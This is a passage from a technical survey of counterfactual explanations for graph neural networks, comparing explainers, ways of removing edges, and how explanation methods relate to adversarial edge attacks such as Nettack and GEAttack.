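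Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic datasets that attach small patterns, such as six-node cycles, to a larger graph. The model has to recognize which nodes belong to a pattern. The method found counterfactuals for most nodes and deleted fewer than three edges on average. Accuracy, which measures whether the deleted edges belong to the pattern, was at least 94 per cent. Accuracy is a fair test of the method only if the trained model also relies on the pattern.

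### Counterfactual explanations and attacks

An evasion attack and a counterfactual explainer solve closely related problems. With $m(G_S)$ for the margin after altering the set $S$, they are

$$\text{attack: }\min_{|S|\le B} m(G_S)\qquad\qquad\text{counterfactual: }\min |S|\ \text{ subject to } m(G_S)<0$$

If the counterfactual method and the attack allow the same edits, the size of the smallest counterfactual set equals the smallest budget at which an attack can succeed, which is two in the four-edge example. With a budget of three, the attack would also delete $c$ or $d$ to lower the margin from −0.5 to −1.0, whereas the counterfactual would still be $\{a,b\}$. A counterfactual is therefore less likely to include edges that the flip doesn't need.

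Attacks typically insert and delete edges, while most counterfactual explainers only delete them. This difference is narrowing. *ATEX-CF* (2026), for example, uses attack techniques to build explanations that involve both insertions and deletions. Plausibility also means different things in the two settings. Nettack preserves the degree distribution to keep the attack unnoticed, whereas a chemist needs a counterfactual molecule that could exist.

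Lucic and colleagues also distinguish attacks from counterfactuals by purpose, since attacks are meant to fool the model and counterfactuals to explain it. They add that attacks on graphs typically aim to lower overall performance rather than change the prediction for one node, but Nettack and many later attacks choose a single target. The model's output for an altered graph also doesn't depend on why the edits were made.

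In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) test whether a change to a graph is adversarial by passing the altered graph to a second, independently trained model. If the second model's prediction also flips, the change probably affects something both models learned from the data. If it doesn't, the change may exploit a quirk of the first model's weights, and they count it as adversarial. This filter is sensible for explaining how the classes differ, but a quirk of the deployed model matters just as much for vulnerability, because the model's prediction still changes.

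### Deletion fidelity and sufficiency scores

Two scores test an explanation $S$ by running the model again. Deletion fidelity is the drop in output when the edges in $S$ are missing, and the sufficiency score is the drop when only those edges remain:

$$F_{\text{del}}(S)=m(G)-m(G\setminus S),\qquad F_{\text{suf}}(S)=m(G)-m(S)$$

Many papers use the probability of the predicted class in place of the margin $m$. High deletion fidelity means that removing the explanation greatly lowers the margin or probability. Low sufficiency scores are better because they mean that the explanation alone preserves the output.

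| Explanation | Score without it | Deletion fidelity | Score with only it | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $a$, $b$ | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $c$, $d$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| $a$, $c$, $d$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Of these explanations, $\{a,c,d\}$ scores highest on sufficiency and $\{a,b\}$ scores highest on deletion fidelity. Deletion fidelity equals the drop in margin used in attacks, so it is the relevant score for vulnerability. But it applies to the whole set. The set $\{a,b\}$ has the highest value in the table, even though each of its edges has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Comparisons also have to fix the number of deleted edges, since deleting more edges often does more damage.

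The word "fidelity" has other meanings in the counterfactual literature. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026) uses it for a score that compares predictions with the true label and is positive only when the model was right before the edits and wrong after them.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Computing either score requires running the model on graphs that may be unlike anything in its training data. A large drop could then mean that the model relied on the deleted edges, or only that the altered graph differs from the training graphs. This problem especially affects sufficiency tests, because they usually keep a handful of edges and discard the rest.

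In an experiment by De Sanctis and colleagues, a GCN distinguished trees, which have no cycles, from graphs with cycles in a synthetic dataset with 100 per cent test accuracy. CF-GNNExplainer flipped 50 per cent of the predictions by deleting edges, and the researchers report that it succeeded only on trees. Deleting edges from a tree cannot create a cycle, so every successful edit caused the model to classify a graph without cycles as having one.

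CF², another explainer that only deletes edges, flipped the same share. On average it changed 0.491 of each graph's structural elements. A tree with 28 nodes has 27 edges, and 27 of those 55 elements is 0.491, so CF² probably deleted every edge. Deleting every edge doesn't show which ones the model used to recognize a tree.

How serious this is depends on what the score is for. The model's response to a graph with no edges doesn't reliably show what evidence it normally uses, but it does show the wrong answer the deployed model would give if those links went missing. A test for missing links should use deletions that could plausibly happen, and few users or databases lose every link at once.

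### Comparisons from 2026

De Sanctis and colleagues also introduced XPlore, which extends CF-GNNExplainer to edge insertions and feature changes. In the original method, the mask multiplies the adjacency matrix, so a missing edge stays at zero and gets no gradient. XPlore starts the mask at the adjacency matrix plus random noise and treats the mask as the graph, so entries can cross the threshold in either direction.

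On 17 of 18 graph-classification datasets, the method flipped the largest share of predictions or tied for the largest. An ablation suggests that the gain comes from allowing more kinds of edits. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, CF-GNNExplainer flipped 10 per cent of the predictions. Allowing edge insertions raised this to 46 per cent, and allowing free feature changes as well raised it to 68 per cent. On the AIDS molecules, the same steps gave 0.1, 0.3 and 30 per cent, so edge edits alone almost never flipped a prediction.

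XPlore's counterfactuals are often very large. On BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, it flipped 82 per cent of the predictions, but on average it changed 2.2 times as many structural elements as the original molecule had. The way the mask is initialised may be partly responsible. In the paper's main description, XPlore keeps an edge if its mask entry is at least zero, and missing edges start at zero plus noise, so about half of them would be present before the first step. An appendix uses a different threshold, which would avoid this. Such a large edit shows that the prediction can change, but doesn't identify a small set of edges that the prediction depends on.

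In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (September 2026), Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias checked more directly whether every edit was necessary. The study covers seven datasets for graph classification and four for node classification. For each counterfactual, they applied subsets of its edits and measured minimality, the share of subsets that left the prediction unchanged. A minimality of 1 means that no smaller subset was enough to change the prediction.

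The comparison also includes a baseline that tries every combination of up to two deletions and two insertions until the prediction flips. The table covers BBBP and BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either a cycle or a house-shaped pattern. Each method's edit count is an average over the graphs whose predictions it flipped.

| Method | BA-2Motifs: flipped | Edits | Minimality | BBBP: flipped | Edits | Minimality |
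|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive baseline | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 65% | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 4.3 | 0.55 | 100% | 16.8 | 0.67 |
| CF² (deletions only) | 79% | 5.1 | 0.38 | 22% | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| D4Explainer | 88% | 36.7 | 0.40 | 90% | 10.5 | 0.73 |
| RSGG-CE | 96% | 8.5 | 0.73 | 34% | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| GIST | 57% | 29.6 | 0.46 | 38% | 28.0 | 0.70 |

On BA-2Motifs, exhaustive search flipped the prediction for every graph with one edit, while the explainers used between 4 and 37 edits. D4Explainer, which generates altered graphs with a diffusion model, made more edits than the average graph has edges. The comparison on BBBP is less direct because exhaustive search timed out on some molecules, and its average number of edits covers only the molecules it flipped. It still flipped nearly two thirds of the molecules with one or two edits, while CF², RSGG-CE and GIST each flipped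 fewer than 40 per cent. For small graphs, exhaustive search is clearly the better way to find vulnerable edges. However, it averaged 43 seconds per molecule on BBBP, and Villia and colleagues note that it doesn't scale to larger graphs.

Only 60 per cent of the single edits that flipped the prediction on BA-2Motifs changed the cycle or house that defines the class. The rest left it intact, so they count as vulnerabilities of the model but explain little about the difference between the classes.

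For node classification, CF-GNNExplainer, the oldest method, did best on several measures. It flipped every tested prediction on Cora and PubMed, with an average of 2.7 and 2.3 deletions respectively. CF² flipped only 4 per cent on Cora. But CF-GNNExplainer's counterfactuals on Cora lowered the probability of the original class by only 0.14 on average, which suggests that the model wasn't very confident to begin with.

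Its minimality there was 0.07, so apparently most smaller subsets of the deletions would also have flipped the prediction. The node scores should be read with some caution, though, because CF-GNNExplainer's minimality on one synthetic dataset was 0.5 when it should be 1. All of its counterfactuals there were single deletions, which can't contain a redundant edit.

An explainer's results also depend on the model it explains. In August, Bechtoldt and Bender tested several explainers on the same classifiers. They rounded fractional edges and features to valid values before checking whether the prediction flipped, then used their second model to confirm the flip. The table gives percentages for Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations.

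| Method | Flipped | Flipped in both models | Edges left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62 | 51 | 40 |
| C2Explainer | 69 | 56 | 0 |
| XPlore | 92 | 59 | 61 |
| D4Explainer | 14 | 13 | 60 |
| GDCE-I | 97 | 89 | 66 |

(The last column subtracts all insertions and deletions, as a share of the original edges, from 100. C2Explainer made more edits than there were edges, which counts as 0.)

About a third of XPlore's flips did not transfer to the second model. Only 5 per cent of its counterfactuals passed a chemical valence check, compared with 74 per cent for GDCE-I. Bechtoldt and Bender designed both the test and GDCE-I, which uses a diffusion model to keep its edits close to real molecules. Even GDCE-I made edits equal to about a third of the original edges, far more than the one or two edits that often sufficed on BBBP.

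With the same data split and random seeds, replacing each explainer's original classifier with the shared one lowered the success rate at flipping predictions from 98 to 69 per cent for C2Explainer and from 82 to 62 per cent for CF². A high success rate in a method's own paper may therefore partly reflect a fragile classifier.

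## What it means to remove an edge

Deletion fidelity depends on how one removes the edges. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two methods, structural deletion and message suppression. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the model recomputes everything that depends on the graph, such as degrees, normalization and attention. Message suppression leaves the edge in place and sets its message to zero, while all other coefficients keep their old values. The trained weights stay fixed in both cases.

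In the toy model, the target averages its own value of 0 with its neighbours' values of 3, 1 and −2. Structural deletion of one edge reduces the divisor from four to three, while message suppression leaves it at four.

| Edge removed | Change under deletion | Change under suppression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (value 3) | −0.83 | −0.75 | −0.08 |
| $b$ (value 1) | −0.17 | −0.25 | +0.08 |
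| $c$ (value −2) | +0.83 | +0.50 | +0.33 |

The tie between $a$ and $c$ disappears. If $s$ is the average of $n$ values, deleting a neighbour with value $x_u$ changes $s$ by $(s-x_u)/(n-1)$, while suppressing the neighbour's message changes $s$ by $-x_u/n$. The effect of deletion therefore depends on how far $x_u$ is from the average, and that of suppression on how far it is from zero. The two changes have opposite signs when $x_u$ lies between zero and the average.

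In this model, the two kinds of removal still flip the same predictions, because dividing the sum of the remaining values by three or by four doesn't change its sign. With a bias term, the results can differ. Suppose the model subtracts 0.3 from the average before comparing it with zero. Deleting $b$ then gives a score of 0.03, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while suppressing $b$'s message gives −0.05, which flips it.

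### When the two agree

Di Mauro and colleagues treat each undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and write a layer as

$$h_v'=\phi\Big(h_v,\ \operatorname*{AGG}_{(u,v)\in E}\big[c_{uv}(E,H)\,\psi(h_u,h_v)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\psi$ computes the message from $u$ to $v$, $c_{uv}$ is its coefficient, AGG combines the incoming messages, and $\phi$ updates the node's vector. The coefficient may depend on the set of arcs $E$ and on the matrix $H$ of all node vectors.

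Structural deletion and message suppression provably give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node vectors. First, the aggregator absorbs zeros, meaning that extra zero messages never change its result. A sum does this, but a mean doesn't, because each zero message adds one to the denominator. Second, the coefficients don't depend on the edge set, so removing an arc doesn't change the coefficients of the remaining arcs.

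The proof goes layer by layer. Neither intervention changes the features, so the first layer computes the same messages in both cases. The surviving messages keep their coefficients, and the suppressed ones add nothing. Every node therefore has the same vector under both interventions, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), meets both conditions. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) writes GIN's aggregation operator as $(1+\varepsilon)I+A$, where $\varepsilon$ adjusts the weight of the node's own vector. Each neighbour's vector has a coefficient of 1 in the sum, regardless of node degrees.

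A sum also preserves the number of neighbours, which a mean can lose. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* reports that GNNs using a mean did no better than random guessing on Reddit graphs whose nodes all had the same feature. The two interventions disagree to an extreme degree in such a model. If every message equals 1, deleting any single edge leaves the average at 1 and has no effect, while suppressing one message out of four lowers the average to 0.75.

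A GCN violates the condition on coefficients because of its degree normalization. Attention networks violate it too, because a node's attention weights must sum to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the edge with the largest weight raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, whereas suppressing its message leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2.

Di Mauro and colleagues measured how large the disagreement can get by running untrained models on a small irregular graph and trying every possible set of removals. The table gives the largest difference in class score between the two interventions. GATv2 is a later version of the graph attention network, and GraphSAGE is a GNN that can use either a sum or a mean.

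| Model | Absorbs zeros | Coefficients independent of edges | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | no | yes | 0.410 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |

The two GraphSAGE models have the same weights, so the aggregator alone accounts for the difference between them.

### The gap comes from the surviving messages

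If the aggregator is a sum, the difference in the first layer has an exact formula. Let $U$ be the set of removed arcs. Structural deletion gives node $v$ the sum

$$\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}c_{uv}(E\setminus U)\,\psi(x_u,x_v)$$

and message suppression gives it

$$\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}c_{uv}(E)\,\psi(x_u,x_v)+\sum_{(u,v)\in U}0$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

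$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u,x_v)$$

The removed messages don't appear in this formula. The whole gap comes from messages that survive and whose coefficients change.

In the toy model, each value has a coefficient of 1/4 in the average. Deleting a neighbour raises the coefficient of each remaining value to 1/3, an increase of 1/12. The remaining values sum to −1 without $a$, to 1 without $b$ and to 4 without $c$, and dividing these sums by 12 gives the differences in the first table. Neighbours $a$ and $c$ are equally far from the average, but the values that remain after deleting each one have different sums.

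Surviving messages can also cancel each other out, so a large shift in coefficients need not produce a large gap. The formula no longer holds in deeper layers, because the node vectors and the messages computed from them already differ. Deleting an undirected edge in a GCN also strengthens the messages that its endpoints send to their other neighbours, so the gap can reach nodes that were not endpoints of the removed edge.

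### GraphMask and the choice of a baseline

Explanation methods had masked messages instead of edges well before this comparison. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced GraphMask, which looks for messages that a model can do without. For every edge in every layer, a small neural network outputs a number $z$, which ends up close to 0 or 1, and the message $m$ becomes

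$$\tilde m=z\,m+(1-z)\,b$$

where $b$ is a learned baseline vector. Training minimizes the number of messages kept, on condition that the model's output stays close to the original.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable on nodes with few. An edge can therefore be needed only for normalization. Replacing its message with a baseline, instead of deleting the edge, removes the message without changing the node's degree.

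Zero is only one possible baseline, and the choice affects the ranking. Replacing a neighbour's value in the toy model with the current average of 0.5 changes the score by −0.625 for $a$, −0.125 for $b$ and +0.625 for $c$. This restores the tie between $a$ and $c$, although the model still divides by four.

GraphMask trains one masking network on many graphs, which makes it less likely to keep a small set of edges that happens to preserve one prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested this on a model that decides whether a central node has more edges of one colour than of another. The model has to count all the edges of both colours, so a faithful explanation should contain them all. GNNExplainer found 16.8 per cent of them, because one edge of the more common colour is enough to preserve the prediction. GraphMask found all of them, but only 26.2 per cent when they optimized the masks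 separately for each graph.

On a three-layer question-answering model, GraphMask kept 27 per cent of the messages and accuracy fell by only 0.4 per cent. One type of edge, which joined mentions with no other relation, supplied most of the messages kept in the bottom layer and none in the layers above. Structural deletion can't reveal this pattern, because it removes an edge from all layers at once.

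GraphMask shows that a fixed vector can replace the messages from the edges it discards, but deleting those edges would also change node degrees, so it isn't necessarily safe. The edges GraphMask keeps aren't necessarily vulnerable, because its objective, like GNNExplainer's, rewards preserving the output.

### What the software removes

Many researchers take their definition of removal from a software library. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for GNNs, an explainer's mask multiplies each message after the layer has computed it (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*). The library computes deletion fidelity by running the model with one minus the explanation's mask (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*). The function that does this still passes the full list of edges to the model (*explainer.py*, from Debian's packaged copy of the library).

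The library therefore "removes" an edge by suppressing the messages sent along it. On a GCN, the library's fidelity score and the drop in margin under an attack such as Nettack measure different things, even for the same edge and the same trained weights. The choice of removal method makes no difference on a GIN.

### Edge Integrated Gradients and its gate

An explainer that perturbs the graph to build its ranking also has to choose a kind of removal. Di Mauro and colleagues studied this with Integrated Gradients (IG), a method that divides the change from a baseline input to the real input among the parts of the input. For edges, the baseline is a graph in which every edge has weight 0. IG raises all the weights together from 0 to 1 and integrates the gradient for each edge along the way:

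$$IG_e=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_e}\Big|_{\text{all gates}=\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The gate $g_e$ is the edge's weight and $f$ is the class score. *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling of Multiplexed Tissue* (2022) used the same formula to find which parts of a tissue sample mattered for predicting tumour stage. The values for all edges add up to the difference between the score with every gate open and the score with every gate closed, a property called completeness.

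A structural gate acts before the model computes degrees or attention, so a half-open gate counts as half an edge. A message gate multiplies the message after the model has computed its coefficient. The two versions give the same output when all gates are fully open, but their outputs differ as the gates open, and they can rank the edges differently.

In the toy model, IG with the message gate gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ values of 0.75, 0.25 and −0.50, which equal the drops in score from suppressing each edge. This agrees with *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey et al., 2025), which shows that IG and the leave-one-out effect coincide for a single linear layer with sum aggregation. IG with the structural gate gives 1.24, 0.32 and −1.07, whereas deletion lowers the score by 0.83, 0.17 and −0.83. Both sets of IG values add up to 0.5, as completeness requires. But the structural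 version averages over graphs with much weaker edges, so it doesn't reproduce the effect of deleting one edge from the intact graph.

### Testing each ranking under both kinds of removal

Di Mauro and colleagues built one IG ranking with each gate and tested both rankings under both kinds of removal. They used nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, and three architectures (GIN, GCN and GATv2). For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth of 2, 3, 4 and 5 layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model.

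For each ranking, they removed the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the arcs and recorded the drop in the score of the originally predicted class. The area under this curve is the deletion area $F$. Its first index gives the gate that built the ranking and its second gives the kind of removal in the test, with $S$ for structural and $M$ for message. Two contrasts compare the rankings:

$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS},\qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM}$$

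If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, deleting the edges chosen by the structural ranking does more damage than deleting those chosen by the message ranking, and the reverse is true for suppression. Their sum $D=C_S+C_M$ measures how much the structural ranking's advantage over the message ranking grows when edges are deleted instead of suppressed.

All nine GIN combinations were controls, and the two kinds of removal gave the same results on them to within $10^{-5}$, the size of rounding errors. The classifiers for the Tox21 molecules were too poor to support conclusions about fidelity. That left 11 combinations, eight with GCN and three with GATv2. $D$ was positive for all ten seeds in 10 of the 11, and both contrasts were positive in nine. The table shows four of those nine and the other two combinations.

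| Dataset | Model | $C_S$ | $C_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

The curve covers removal fractions from 0 to 0.5, so dividing an area by 0.5 gives an average drop. On Mutagenicity, when the test used structural deletion, the structural ranking lowered the GCN's class score by about 1.8 more than the message ranking did. On Synth-Dist, the message ranking did more damage under both kinds of removal. On BA-2Motifs, the estimate of $D$ was −0.26 with an interval that included zero, and it was positive with two layers but negative with three or more.

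When measured on the margin, which decides whether a prediction flips, $D$ was positive in nine combinations and both contrasts were positive in eight. The results also depended on whether one arc or both arcs of an undirected edge were removed. Deleting one arc leaves the message in the other direction intact, but when a friendship ends or a bond breaks, the connection is lost in both directions. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both arcs together, both contrasts were positive in all 11 combinations.

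These results show that how a test removes edges can change which method looks better. They are less informative about the few edges that decide a prediction, because the smallest removal in the test was 10 per cent of the arcs, which is six arcs for a molecule with 30 bonds. The two rankings could share the same top edge and still have quite different areas.

The evidence from GNNExplainer is weaker. Di Mauro and colleagues built its mask with each kind of removal, and each mask had the larger area under its own kind in only four of the 11 combinations. On BA-MultiShapes, each mask did more damage under the other kind. They also kept the rankings from PyTorch Geometric's version fixed and changed only the test. This clearly altered the area in seven combinations, favouring suppression in five and deletion in two. But restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave weakly correlated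 rankings, and a pilot with up to 1,600 training steps didn't stabilize them. Some differences between the two masks may therefore come from the random start.

Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim either kind of removal is correct, or that a larger deletion area means a better explanation. They tested only graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations involved molecules, so the effect of attention can't be separated from that of the data. Message suppression can also produce internal states that never occurred in training, so it doesn't avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

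### Matching the removal to the question

Structural deletion, as in Nettack and CF-GNNExplainer, is the right test when a link is missing from the data. When a user ends a friendship or a database omits a citation, the model receives a graph with lower degrees and computes its coefficients from those degrees. A ranking built with message masks can still be used to choose candidates, but testing each one requires running the model again on the edited graph. If the link was already missing during training, the model must also be retrained.

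A failed message channel is a different event. *Decentralized Inference with Graph Neural Networks in Wireless Communication Systems* (Lee, Yu and Dai, 2021) considers devices that each run a copy of a trained GNN, store the coefficients they need and receive their neighbours' features by radio. With coded transmission, a device discards any packet it can't decode. If it replaces the lost features with zeros and keeps its stored coefficients, the failure is message suppression. If it drops the neighbour from its list and recomputes the coefficients, the failure is structural deletion. Without coding, noise flips individual bits, so the message arrives altered, which is neither kind of removal. *Stochastic Graph Neural Networks* (Gao, Isufi and Ribeiro, 2020) includes random link losses during training so that the model learns to cope with them.

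Message suppression is also suitable for measuring how much the model's computation relies on the content of one message. Deleting the edge would also change the weights of all the other messages, which would mix the two effects. The result of suppression still depends on the baseline, and it may not predict what happens if the edge disappears. In the toy model with a bias of −0.3, suppressing $b$'s message flips the prediction, but deleting the edge doesn't.

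## Testing explanations against attacks

An explainer's ranking could help find vulnerable nodes or edges even if it only correlates with damage, meaning that higher-ranked elements do more damage on average. A stronger requirement is that nearly all the most damaging elements are close to the top, which makes the ranking useful as a filter because an exact search can skip the rest. The most demanding test is whether removing the top $k$ elements together does more damage than removing any other set of $k$.

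A ranking can contain relevant edges and still fail as a filter. In the four-edge example, GNNExplainer with a small size penalty keeps $a$, $c$ and $d$ but drops $b$, which every flip requires. Deleting $a$, $c$ and $d$ causes only 40 per cent of the largest drop possible with three deletions.

### How often an element appears in explanations

Arike (2024), in *Beyond Spectral Graph Theory*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested for a correlation between explanations and attacks. He trained a two-layer GCN and a two-layer GAT on Cora and on a graph of 4,057 authors from the DBLP database, where edges join co-authors. He then used GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients to explain the prediction for every node, and counted how many explanations each node or edge appeared in.

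Arike sorted the elements by this count into ten groups of equal size. He removed a random half of one group at a time, or 5 per cent of all nodes or edges, and repeated this ten times per group. The trained weights stayed the same. He measured the relative change in the class scores,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

where $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the scores before and after the removal.

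Removing nodes that appeared in more explanations changed the scores more. This trend was statistically significant in all 16 combinations of graph, model, explainer and cut-off for including an edge in an explanation, with p-values of at most 0.012. Removing edges that appeared in more explanations instead changed the scores less. This trend was significant in only 7 of 16 combinations, although Arike suggests that a straight line fits some of the curves badly because they are L-shaped.

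He also changed the weights of 5 per cent of the edges in the DBLP graph at random, keeping the overall size of the weights the same. For the GCN, the results resembled those for edge removal. The GAT's output hardly changed. Only 2 of the 8 trends were significant.

The result for nodes may mostly reflect degree. A node with many neighbours affects many predictions, so it has more chances to appear in an explanation, and removing it also deletes more edges. Arike didn't compare his groups with groups ranked by degree. His plots include a baseline for each model, but he doesn't define it.

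Degree could also help explain the reversed trend for edges. Suppose each node's score is the average of its own value and its neighbours' values, and one neighbour's value differs from this average by 0.5. If the node has 49 neighbours, deleting the edge to that neighbour changes the score by $0.5/49$, or about 0.01. If it has only one neighbour, the change is 0.5. Arike's measure squares the changes, so it takes $49^2=2{,}401$ of the small changes to match the large one. Edges at high-degree nodes can therefore appear in many explanations but contribute little to the total.

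Arike found little support for a related explanation, that rarely chosen edges often belong to nodes with only one or two neighbours. The trend weakened but didn't reverse when he banned removals that left a node isolated. The change in scores did closely follow the number of disconnected pieces the graph broke into. He suggests that fragmentation cuts off information in sparse regions, but didn't test this.

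The thesis provides no evidence about the worst set. Each test on Cora removed either about 135 nodes or 5 per cent of the edges, and measured the change in scores rather than the number of flipped predictions. Arike also didn't compare the explainers' choices with those of an attack.

### An attack guided by explanations

Chanda, Heidari Gheshlaghi and Yahya Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, used explanations to choose where to attack. Their method has four steps:

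1. Explain the prediction for every node and keep the top $k$ edges of each explanation.
2. Combine these edges, and treat every node that they touch as important.
3. Add edges between random pairs of important nodes from different classes.
4. Delete random edges between important nodes of the same class.

The trained weights stay fixed. The method can also insert edges because it uses explanations to select nodes rather than edges. An explanation of the existing graph can't rank edges that aren't in it. The table gives the percentage of test nodes that a GCN misclassified. GNNExplainer kept two edges per explanation and PGExplainer kept 1,000.

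| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 28.3 |
| GNNExplainer, mostly insertions | 35.5 | 51.7 |
| GNNExplainer, mostly deletions | 30.4 | 39.6 |
| PGExplainer, mostly insertions | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| PGExplainer, mostly deletions | 26.4 | 36.5 |

The attacks that mostly inserted edges changed the number of edges by less than 5 per cent, while those that mostly deleted edges changed it by far more. If the 5 per cent figure is a net change, insertions and deletions partly cancel out, and the total number of edits could be well above 5 per cent of the number of edges.

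To test whether the explainer helped, Chanda and colleagues repeated the attack on Cora with nodes chosen at random from the whole graph. Restricting the attack to important nodes caused more errors at every ratio of insertions to deletions they tried. This is evidence that explanations are useful as a filter, but they compared the filter only with random choice. The filter is also broad, since two edges from each of Cora's 2,708 explanations could include as many as 5,416 of the 10,556 directed edges in the data.

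Chanda and colleagues also compare their attack with stronger methods, but they apparently took the figures for those methods from earlier papers rather than running them on the same models. On Cora, they give error rates of 31.0 per cent for a version of projected gradient descent, 32.7 for Metattack and 33.1 for their own attack. The Metattack figure is for an attack on the training of DeepWalk, which learns node representations from random walks. Their figure is for a GCN with fixed weights, after subtracting the difference in accuracy between the unattacked models. A gap of 0.4 points between such different experiments doesn't show that the explanation-guided attack is as strong as Metattack.

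### Exposing edges that an attacker added

If an attacker flips a prediction by adding edges, an explanation of the wrong prediction might reveal those edges. GNNExplainer is better suited to this task than to finding vulnerable edges, because it looks for edges that preserve the prediction, and the added edges support the wrong one. GNNExplainer can't reveal an attack that only deletes edges, since the deleted edges are no longer in the graph.

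*Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* tested this idea and introduced GEAttack, an attack designed to avoid exposure. The 2021 version covered only GNNExplainer, and Fan, Xu and colleagues added PGExplainer in the 2023 version. They attacked a two-layer GCN with fixed weights, and each attack could add as many edges to a target as the target already had.

GEAttack minimizes a loss with two parts:

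$$-\log P(\hat y\mid\hat A)+\lambda\sum_{j\in N(t)}M^{(T)}_{tj}B_{tj}$$

The first part rewards changing target $t$'s prediction to a chosen wrong class $\hat y$ on the altered graph $\hat A$. The second penalizes added edges that GNNExplainer would rank highly, so the attack can leave the original edges visible in the explanation. $M^{(T)}_{tj}$ is the explainer's mask value for the edge between $t$ and $j$, and $B_{tj}$ is 1 if the edge was missing from the original graph and 0 otherwise.

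The mask itself depends on the altered graph, so GEAttack imitates the explainer's training:

$$M^{(k)}=M^{(k-1)}-\eta\,\nabla_M\mathcal L_{\text{explainer}}\big(\hat A,M^{(k-1)}\big)$$

After $T$ of these steps, it differentiates the whole loss with respect to the adjacency matrix, adds the edge with the most favourable gradient, and starts again. Fewer than three steps were enough for good results. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. On Cora, the attack changed every prediction to the chosen class until $\lambda$ exceeded 20, after which its success rate fell.

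The next table gives results for Cora and for ACM, a graph that joins papers by the same author. "Success" is the percentage of targets changed to the chosen class, and "found" is the percentage of added edges among GNNExplainer's top 15. NDCG, the ranking score, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the added edges are nearer the top.

| Attack | Cora: success | Found | Ranking score | ACM: success | Found | Ranking score |
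|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges to the chosen class | 62.6 | 55.4 | 34.2 | 63.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Fast Gradient Attack | 100 | 72.8 | 43.4 | 100 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Nettack | 100 | 63.8 | 36.5 | 98.0 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| GEAttack | 100 | 65.0 | 35.6 | 100 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer has the potential to detect adversarial edges, but the evidence is modest. On Cora, its 15 top-ranked edges included 64 per cent of the edges added by Nettack and 55 per cent of those added at random. The random edges weren't harmless, as they changed nearly two thirds of the predictions. A list of 15 edges is also long for a sparse graph. If 30 edges can affect a target, 15 chosen at random would include half of the added edges on average. Connecting the target to nodes of its own class would provide a better control, because most of those edges should support the correct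 prediction.

Redundant edges may also limit detection. If an attacker adds four edges that carry the same message and one is enough to preserve the wrong prediction, GNNExplainer can leave the other three out of its explanation. Removing only the edge in the explanation would leave the attack working.

GEAttack hid its edges much better than Nettack on ACM but hardly better on Cora, where the difference in ranking score was smaller than the variation between runs. Avoiding nodes in the original explanation didn't help the gradient attack on Cora, where its ranking score stayed at about 43. On CiteSeer, with PGExplainer as the inspector, Nettack's edges had a ranking score of 23.1, compared with 16.5 for GEAttack and 14.9 for random edges. PGExplainer could therefore distinguish Nettack's edges from random ones, although it ranked only 40 per cent of Nettack's edges in its top 15.

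### Changing an explanation without changing the prediction

An attacker may also want to change the explanation without changing the prediction. For example, a platform might use explanations to decide which of a malicious account's contacts to investigate. The attacker could direct suspicion towards ordinary users by adding a few edges.

The four-edge example shows how little this can take. Add an edge $e$ whose message is slightly stronger than those of $a$ and $b$:

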